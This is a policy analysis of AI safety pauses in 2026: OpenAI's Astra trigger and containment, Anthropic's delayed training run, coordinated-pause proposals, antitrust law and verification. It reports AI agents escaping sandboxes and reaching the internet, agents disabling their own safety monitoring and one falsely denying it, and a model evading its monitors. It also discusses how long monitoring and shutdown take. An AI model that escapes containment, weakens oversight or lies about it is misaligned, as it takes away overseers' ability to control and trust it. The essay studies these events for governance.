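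The proposal would considerably change the 2025 framework, which lets training continue until a model reaches a trigger. Every large RL run would need a written justification, whatever the model's test results. But OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and it appears not to have published a finished replacement for the 2025 version by early December. Astra therefore went on sale under rules spread over several posts and a system card, rather than under the updated framework OpenAI had expected to have by then.

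### Did OpenAI follow its rule?

OpenAI has a good case that the system worked. The company wrote down a danger in advance, tested for it, and acted before it had proof. It delayed a valuable product and its successors, spent heavily on monitoring, and told the public within a day. It did not publicly invoke its escape clause, although competitors could gain from the delay. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution".

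The written trigger probably helped. OpenAI would have improved its sandboxes after the Hugging Face incident anyway, but the framework gave staff a reason to single out Astra and gave the company a defined term, "Critical", that officials and journalists could look up. Anthropic had no such rule when it withheld Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's actions are harder to reconcile with the word "halt" in the rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August it would follow its framework by slowing development until it had the right safeguards, but the framework required a halt. On 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing was continuing because it met the new security rules, although no Critical standard had been published.

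One way OpenAI could defend this is to say that the halt applies only to a model that has reached the Critical level, and that in August it had only been unable to rule this out. This is a fair reading of the text, but it fits poorly with how OpenAI applied the High level, since it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. It also makes the halt easy to avoid. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August, and on 1 September it declared both that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient. On this reading, OpenAI would have had to stop everything only if it had concluded that it had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, and it never publicly held that view.

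The second defence is stronger. OpenAI announced stricter controls on 7 August and paused work that did not meet them, so it arguably did specify safeguards and let work continue only where they were in place. The rule is meant to prevent people from developing a dangerous model without protection, and stopping a well-contained test of Astra's alignment would not serve that purpose. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

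But anyone who makes this defence has to accept the critics' main point, which is that OpenAI wrote the missing requirements in a few weeks, while it wanted to release the model they were holding up, and then decided that it had met them. The speed alone does not prove that the requirements were weak, since OpenAI had been building cyber safeguards since February and had months of experience with internal monitoring. Still, nobody outside the company could tell whether the requirements were demanding or had been written to be easy to meet.

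If OpenAI had published even a short list of measurable requirements on 7 August, people could have checked Astra against it on 1 September. The list might have included a maximum jailbreak rate, a minimum detection rate for sabotage, and a maximum time to stop an agent that had broken its limits. OpenAI came closest with its 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious work, which it described on 18 August and which was soon tested in practice.

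### Whether the safeguards held

About 20 September, less than three weeks after the release, an agent in one of OpenAI's training environments reached the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. An automatic system should then have shut the run down, but it failed and the agent kept going. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026).

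OpenAI's monitoring met the August rules, but its containment did not. OpenAI had aimed for an alert within 30 minutes and got one in half that time. Its teams then had another 30 minutes to pause the run unless they established that the alarm was false, and they paused it well over an hour after that deadline. A model had also escaped the sandbox, which the new network controls were supposed to prevent.

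OpenAI paused RL training again, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. The incident shows that OpenAI had restarted frontier training in August before its containment was dependable. It does not show that the safeguards around the released version of Astra had failed, because the models involved were experimental. To its credit, OpenAI stopped again even though no new capability trigger required it to.

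A month later, Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) that OpenAI would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. This safeguard is simpler than those OpenAI built in August, but models lose whatever they could have learned from working online.

By then David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to. It could point to August and September as times when it had done so. Robinson was well placed to judge how the company treats its own rules, but his criticism was too general to show whether a particular safeguard worked.

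OpenAI's disclosures in October are more specific. By the middle of the month it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, before the new safeguards, so they are better evidence of why OpenAI needed the safeguards than of how well the safeguards worked.

On 20 October, OpenAI said that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign", an agent pursuing its task too persistently, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Even a benign cause would be a serious problem for OpenAI, because it had made monitoring one of its main conditions for continuing to train and sell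 such models.

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report on the overview, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that training now takes place offline and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

*Control Room* describes OpenAI's stopping mechanism, a central system connected to every research workload that runs a model. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down. This addresses the failure that let the agent keep running in September.

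The 35 seconds begin only when a person decides to intervene or an automatic monitor triggers an intervention. If an alert takes 30 minutes to arrive and staff use the full 30 minutes that the August rules allowed for investigation, a model could run for an hour before the 35 seconds begin. The automatic stop removes most of that delay when a model reaches the internet. For other kinds of misbehaviour, a fast stop depends on someone noticing the problem, especially if an agent has first weakened the monitoring.

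## Anthropic delays its next training run, November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could provide at the time. Amodei said the delay did not follow an incident or any credible concern about one. OpenAI had slowed down that summer and autumn after security incidents and an alarming test result.

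Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. In the paragraph announcing the delay, Amodei doesn't name any test that the security or alignment work must pass before training can start.

### What stopped and what carried on

Amodei described several separate steps, which some headlines merged into a single pause on releasing the next model.

| Area | What Anthropic did | Duration |
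|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Moved the start from November to January | At least six weeks |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused it, which pushed back some launches | Until the misuse classifiers improve |
| Internal use of one frontier model | Limited it while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring | No dates given |
| Technical staff | Moved dozens to safety work, then began moving more than 100 others | Indefinite |
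| New models in capabilities research | Will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier | An experiment |

The pause in releases resembles Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in April. Amodei explained that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

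*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the staff came mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, RL and inference (running finished models). They included several senior leaders.

According to a Chinese news report, 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), Anthropic said its safety work had included finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company was also cleaning its training data and using Claude to write more of its own software, so that it would depend less on other companies' code. It had begun to check whether major new algorithms would make a model less aligned or harder to monitor before using them in training. The reasoning of OpenAI's Astra had been harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

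The current Claude models stayed available to customers (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Research and development also continued, and none of the press reports mentions a pause in RL. If RL did continue, Anthropic could keep improving the models it had already pretrained.

### A delay that no trigger required

Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, but since February, meeting that threshold had not by itself required the company to pause.

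In his essay, Amodei called the company's actions "first steps towards voluntarily following" rules he wants governments to adopt, and said Anthropic hoped to formalize them over time. He described the 14-day wait as an experiment. The other steps are decisions about particular models and teams, and Anthropic could reverse them without changing its safety framework.

This delay may be easier for outsiders to check than earlier ones. Anthropic now has embedded evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They could probably tell whether a large pretraining run had started, though the public would learn of it only if Anthropic let them report it.

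They might also be able to answer a question raised on LessWrong on the day of the announcement. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and was now using its chips for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic had announced a fake pause so publicly, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

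In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. If Anthropic stopped believing it could be built safely, he wrote, the company would stop. The delay is consistent with his position, since one company can postpone one training run without the whole field stopping. But his position suggests that Anthropic would not extend the delay for long while its rivals carried on.

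A commenter on the LessWrong post illustrated this position with numbers. If a company believes that AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if the company builds it quickly, but a 60 percent chance if a rival does, then stopping alone would seem to make a good outcome less likely. The argument assumes that stopping lets the rival determine the outcome, which a six-week delay might not do. It also works for any company that trusts itself more than its competitors, so OpenAI could make the same argument about Anthropic.

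### Why six weeks may postpone danger by only days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The group uses a computer model of AI progress in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. The group can add a policy to the model, such as a delay, and see how much later AI reaches milestones like fully automating AI research.

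The key assumption is that Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Researchers can still use existing models to write code, run experiments and find better ways to train. When pretraining starts in January, the new model benefits from everything they have learned since November. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research.

A much simpler calculation than the group's shows how this shrinks the delay. Suppose the new model makes research 5 percent faster than the current ones do. During the 42-day delay, the company does 42 days' worth of research at the current pace, but with the new model it would have done 44.1 days' worth. Once the new model arrives, the company makes up the missing 2.1 days' worth in two days.

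If the new model made research 50 percent faster, the company would lose 21 days' worth of research at its current pace and need 14 days at the faster pace to catch up. In general, if the model makes research *s* times as fast, the lasting delay is 42 × (1 − 1/*s*) days. This delay is small only if the next model is a modest improvement on those already in use.

How much of the six-week delay remains also depends on which model first becomes dangerous. If it is the delayed model, most of the delay remains, because work with older models can't replace the missing training run. If it is several generations away, Anthropic has time to catch up before reaching it.

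Evidence about Anthropic's own speed suggests a somewhat longer delay than the group's median. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If AI explained all of the doubling, and four successive models had contributed equally, each would have made research about 19 percent faster. By the formula above, a six-week delay would then set Anthropic back about a week.

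The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it would apply to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

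The mathematician Olle Häggström considered the offer absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

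Amodei wrote his essay before these estimates appeared, but it suggests a reply. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and the engineers doing that work get the full six weeks no matter how little the delay affects later models. If they can fix a known weakness in that time, the delay is useful even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. The estimate also covers only the postponed training run, not the effect of moving more than 100 people off the teams that make models more capable.

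This reply is persuasive about security, where engineers can list faults and repair them. It is weaker for alignment, where nobody knows how long the remaining problems will take to solve. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic's November steps gain far less time than that.

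### What stopping costs

The cost of a delay depends partly on what the company does with its chips. Suppose it has reserved $50 million of computing a week for a pretraining run. If the chips sit idle for six weeks, the company wastes $300 million. If it uses them to serve customers or run other experiments, it may lose very little. But if those experiments make models more capable, the delay slows progress less, so the cheapest ways to pause may also be the least effective.

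Anthropic had been short of computing capacity earlier in the year and probably had other uses for the chips. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Johnson, Nolan and Lotz, 2026) does not report what Anthropic did with them.

Anthropic kept its revenue from existing models but had to wait for revenue from the launches it postponed. Amodei called the delays to release and internal use "costly", though the press reports give no figure. He considered six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

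In July, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research.

The delay was also an early test of Anthropic as a public company. It had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Amodei promised that day to resist commercial and political pressure over how fast the company developed AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026).

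Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, closing at $106.45. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that they had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before. Karnofsky had argued that a pause early in 2026 would make it easier for Anthropic's rivals to raise money, but the rise in its share price gives no sign of that.

However, one day's trading is weak evidence about how investors would treat a more serious pause, such as a year with no new products. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to break encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought them exaggerated, but they may have attracted buyers. Investors also knew that Anthropic was still selling its current models and might start training again in January.

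Shareholders may have little power to stop such a pause directly. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* (Olson, 2026), published shortly before the debut, said that Anthropic seemed to want Wall Street's money without giving investors much say in running the company. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic and working there less attractive.

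Employees who own shares also have a personal stake. Someone with 10,000 shares gained $145,700 on paper on 30 November, and would lose that gain if a longer pause returned the price to its earlier level. This need not change anyone's judgement about safety, but the people who would have to recommend or carry out a pause could now see each day how much money it might cost them.

In its first RSP, in 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training. A serious plan might include cash reserves, computing contracts that let the company reduce or postpone spending, and a warning to investors. Press coverage of the November delay mentions no such plan. The $81 billion Anthropic raised for growth gives it a large cushion, but does not show that it has prepared to forgo that growth. The delay also did little to test the company's preparations,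 because existing products kept bringing in revenue.

### Whether progress catches up after a delay

Critics of pauses often argue that progress jumps once training resumes, because chips and ideas accumulate during the pause. annawang (2026) calls the accumulated ideas an "algorithmic overhang" in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. If better methods let a company get three times as much out of the same chips each year, a run that starts six weeks late would get about 13 percent more out of them. The gain would be larger if new chips had also arrived.

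Ideas that pile up during a delay reduce the time it gains, but they do not normally make the dangerous model arrive earlier than it would have without the delay. However, if a company skips a step and trains a much stronger model next, its safety staff have less chance to find problems in a model of intermediate strength. Ideas pile up fastest when research continues during the delay, as it did at Anthropic. A pause that also covered research would let fewer pile up, but would cost more.

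The usual argument for a delay is that it gives safety researchers time, and they can use that time better now than in 2023, when campaigners published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The models of 2023 could do little on their own, so researchers had to study many of the expected dangers in theory or in artificial settings. By the end of summer 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had escaped from internal test environments, and some had broken into real systems. Researchers can examine what those models did and test whether a new monitor would have caught them. What they learn will remain useful after AI development reaches the point it would have reached without the delay.

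During a delay before pretraining, however, researchers can study only existing models. If the greatest danger comes from abilities that appear in the next model, they learn more if the company trains it and then holds it back for tests. Annawang proposes a rule under which a company could continue training but could use each new version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90.

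Anthropic's 14-day wait is similar but less strict, because it bars new models only from research aimed at improving the capabilities of later models. Two weeks may also be too short. Annawang expects more capable models to have problems that testers cannot find quickly, for example in how they behave over long tasks or in large groups.

### Whether any rival slowed down

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day with an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports no new delay at OpenAI. The company had delayed training in September, after one of its models reached the internet, but that was before Anthropic's delay and so could not have been a response to it.

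Johnson, Nolan and Lotz mention no matching delay by Google, Meta or xAI. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed in September with Amodei's call to slow down. They risked little by agreeing, but any of them that postponed a major training run would have lost time to the others.

A few days is too short to judge whether other companies will follow Anthropic's example. Amodei believes that responsible practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top", partly because companies compete for staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says those companies then become much more interested in adopting those practices. That process could take months to affect another company's training schedule.

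In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the method can work, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Companies that copy Anthropic's safety practices may also copy its speed.

The two leading companies began to exchange data that could help them slow down together. In November OpenAI released a record of how its pretraining had improved over time, along with a proposal for common limits. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

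## Proposals for developers to pause together

Anthropic's November delay gave its rivals at least six weeks to catch up. In a coordinated pause, several developers would stop together under agreed conditions, so none would lose ground to the others. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI called for shared limits, but by early December no group of leading developers had agreed to pause.

Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that the company wanted several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. The developers would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

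### The 2023 scheme for a shared pause

Felstead considers a plan from 2023 the most developed one. Its authors, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked at GovAI and proposed five steps:

1. Developers, outside testers or both check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and keeps it off the market. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and publishes no related research.
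3. Other developers hear of the failure from the company, a public announcement or a third party. They then stop the same kinds of work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it better against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, a failed test at one company stops work at the others, whereas a company's own safety framework covers only its own models. If the scheme had been in force in April 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview had failed a test of its hacking ability, Anthropic would have had to stop developing the model as well as withhold it. OpenAI would probably have had to hold back GPT-5.5, which it released 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

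A company also loses less by testing honestly if the pause is shared. A company that stops alone after a bad result falls behind its rivals, but if everyone stops, it loses only revenue. It still has some reason to hide the result, and its rivals have a reason to argue that their own models are different enough to be exempt.

Alaga and Schuett don't specify which models count as similar or what score counts as failing, though they suggest judging similarity by size, design, training data and computing. They want pauses to be rare because a pause is so intrusive, but their proposal fails if a test misses a dangerous model. In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about one clause in OpenAI's own framework, so rival companies would probably argue much more over terms this loose.

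To prepare for the scheme, developers would also need to find other uses for their chips during a pause, and should avoid promising release dates. They could not let people download the weights of frontier models, because nobody can restrict access to a model once others have copies.

The scheme comes in four versions. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Developers could instead sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions, or all hire the same auditor, who would test their models and tell every developer to pause if any model failed. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pauses.

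The auditor version works best with a single auditor. If companies A and B hire one firm and company C hires another, the first firm has no contract that lets it stop C when A's model fails. Auditors who compete for clients also have a reason to be lenient, since a developer that dislikes a result can switch to another auditor. Developers could test each other's models instead, but Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of experts that found little support for this.

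### Why antitrust law stands in the way

In a joint pause, competitors agree not to develop or sell something for a while. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are the classic example, and Felstead warns that a court might see a pause as one.

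Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make engineering work dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies.

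The legal risk depends on the version of the scheme:

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign an agreement to pause | High, because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| Each developer has a separate contract with the same auditor | In between, because one company's failed test still stops another's product |
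| A law requires the pause | Largely disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A pause is more likely to hold if companies make firm commitments, notify each other, check compliance and penalise anyone who breaks the agreement. Those terms would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed, so companies cannot easily reduce the legal risk by drafting the agreement more carefully.

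A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages. Customers could bring class actions, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials approved of the pause. Felstead expects the prospect of years in court to deter companies even if they would eventually win.

Government approval would help, but how much depends on its form. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, have opened an inquiry into how competitors may work together. They could publish guidance on when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. This would make a lawsuit by the federal government less likely, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue. A law requiring developers to stop at stated capability thresholds would remove most of the problem. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

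The law reasonably treats such agreements as suspect. Companies that jointly delay better models can keep selling their current ones without fear that a competitor will overtake them, so they might present an ordinary cartel as a safety measure. Felstead therefore wants a narrow exception with strict conditions.

### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. His plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

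He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not propose stopping all training. The Hugging Face incident was one reason for his urgency. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

On 30 November, Amodei added what he called an early outline of a federal law, with five principles:

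- A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve later models, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
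- The government controls the pace of the frontier, for example by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

He wants the law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. This goes further than Anthropic's June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked for regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator for each frontier developer.

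OpenAI's chief executive and president, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

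| Proposal | What fires the trigger | What must then happen | Who checks | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett's scheme | A model fails a dangerous-capability test | Its developer and others pause work on similar models | The developers, an auditor or a regulator | The failing score, and which models are "similar" |
| Amodei's waiting period | A company trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities" | The company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models | Embedded evaluators, and an agency that can lengthen the wait | How much better "significantly greater" is |
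| Amodei's power to block | A model poses an "unacceptable risk", or passes a threshold without matching safeguards | The government may stop its training, internal use or release | Government agencies or licensed testers | The thresholds, and which safeguards match them |
| OpenAI's shared limits | A model reaches an agreed capability threshold | The developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient before going further | Not stated | Where the first limit lies, and the penalty for passing it |

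OpenAI's plan resembles the triggers in existing safety frameworks, except that every developer would use the same ones. Unlike the GovAI scheme, it would not automatically stop the other developers when one company's model failed a test. That might make the plan easier to defend in court, but it would still be an agreement among competitors to limit how good their products become. OpenAI would do better to ask governments to set the limits.

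OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next word, perplexity is exp(−average of ln *p*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten scores 10, and one that gives it one in eight scores 8.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and falls smoothly as models improve, which makes it easier to compare companies. But the companies would have to use the same text and keep it secret so that nobody could train on it. Perplexity also measures general ability rather than any particular danger. It is most useful for pretraining and may miss much of what a model learns in later training, such as how to carry out a long attack on a computer network. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still produce a much more dangerous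 model through reinforcement learning.

Monitoring is a sensible place for the first threshold, because most other safeguards against a misbehaving model depend on noticing what it does. OpenAI's tests suggest this threshold may already be close, because GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. A strict monitoring requirement might therefore have applied to that model, which OpenAI released in September.

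Because so much is undefined, critics can doubt that the limit would ever stop anyone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on a first attempt at a shared trigger, but OpenAI had been working on the idea for months. On 21 September, it had already asked in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* for common measurements, incident reporting, and complementary national and international standards.

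Amodei's waiting period is the most concrete of these ideas. He calls it "a control rod" for the loop in which AI improves AI, comparing it to the rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock used the same computer model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hoped for.

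The power to block models could gain more time, but someone would have to judge each model's safety. Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a phrase that fairly describes how the Commerce Department acted in June. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputes while the science of risk assessment is so weak. His group, the AI Futures Project, prefers to cap the computing power companies may use for AI research. An inspector could check compliance with a cap without deciding whether a model is safe, but a company with better ideas would still progress faster than others under the same cap.

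### What governments have agreed

The main American agreement is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* also lists internal monitoring and reports that the signatories left open the possibility of later legislation.

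"Morally binding" means that no court can enforce the terms. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The reported terms include no capability level at which a company must stop.

The accord did acquire deadlines on 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the six companies.

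| Deadline | What the companies must have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor the safety of their models, and hired an outside auditor to do the same |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards for internal controls |

The dates come from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

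These audits could still become useful for a pause if all six companies' auditors used the same standards, because a government could later ask them to check for a capability trigger. But each company hires its own auditors, which creates the problem of rival auditors. The auditors will also start before the January deadline for the control standards, so at first they may have little to measure the companies against.

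When Trump announced the task force, he put the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman in charge, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). One of the two federal antitrust enforcers therefore helps lead the talks. That may reassure companies about antitrust action by the FTC, but it doesn't protect them from state officials or private lawsuits.

On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the talks could reach companies that the White House accord does not. The announced aims do not include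 a capability trigger or a pause.

Direct contacts between the United States and China have produced less. In September, when Trump hosted a state visit, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps in his November essay. A hotline could carry the kind of warning that Alaga and Schuett want developers to send each other, but neither country has promised to pause after receiving one.

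### How anyone could check that a pause was real

Anthropic could not see what OpenAI had stopped in September, and OpenAI could not tell whether Anthropic had started a training run in November. A joint pause would therefore need someone whom both companies trusted and gave access to.

Amodei intends embedded evaluators to fill this role. They would check whether a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Unlike an auditor who receives only a finished model, someone inside the company can read internal plans, talk to engineers and see what is running on the chips.

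Anthropic committed to the arrangement alone in September, and Amodei reported by 30 November that evaluators had begun work. They have not yet had to confirm a pause shared with a competitor. To make that possible, another developer would also have to admit evaluators, and both companies would have to let them share their findings. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company's contract with an auditor give the auditor the right to notify other developers.

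Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf is right about the penalties, because evaluators who discovered a secret training run could tell the company, and perhaps the public, but could not stop the run. Amodei's proposed law would partly address this by making evaluators compulsory and letting the government block a model.

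Checks on computing could support the evaluators, since large training runs need many chips in known places. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful calculations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^24 a day in total. If an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 calculations, the company could reach the limit in 12 days with all its chips, or in about four months with a tenth of them. Inspectors who only count chips would know that the company could break the agreement, but not whether it had.

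Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Pretraining keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy on one job for weeks, which is fairly easy to recognise. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot, because much of it involves a model writing answers, as it does for customers. Inspectors might need secure records from the chips themselves and access to some of the company's code. Companies would worry about their secrets, and governments would worry even more if the inspectors came from a rival country.

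Counting chips cannot reveal better training methods that researchers work out on paper or in small experiments. A pause limited to large runs would therefore be the easiest kind to verify, but it would let most research continue. An international agreement would also require governments to find undeclared chips, which means tracking chips from the factory onwards.

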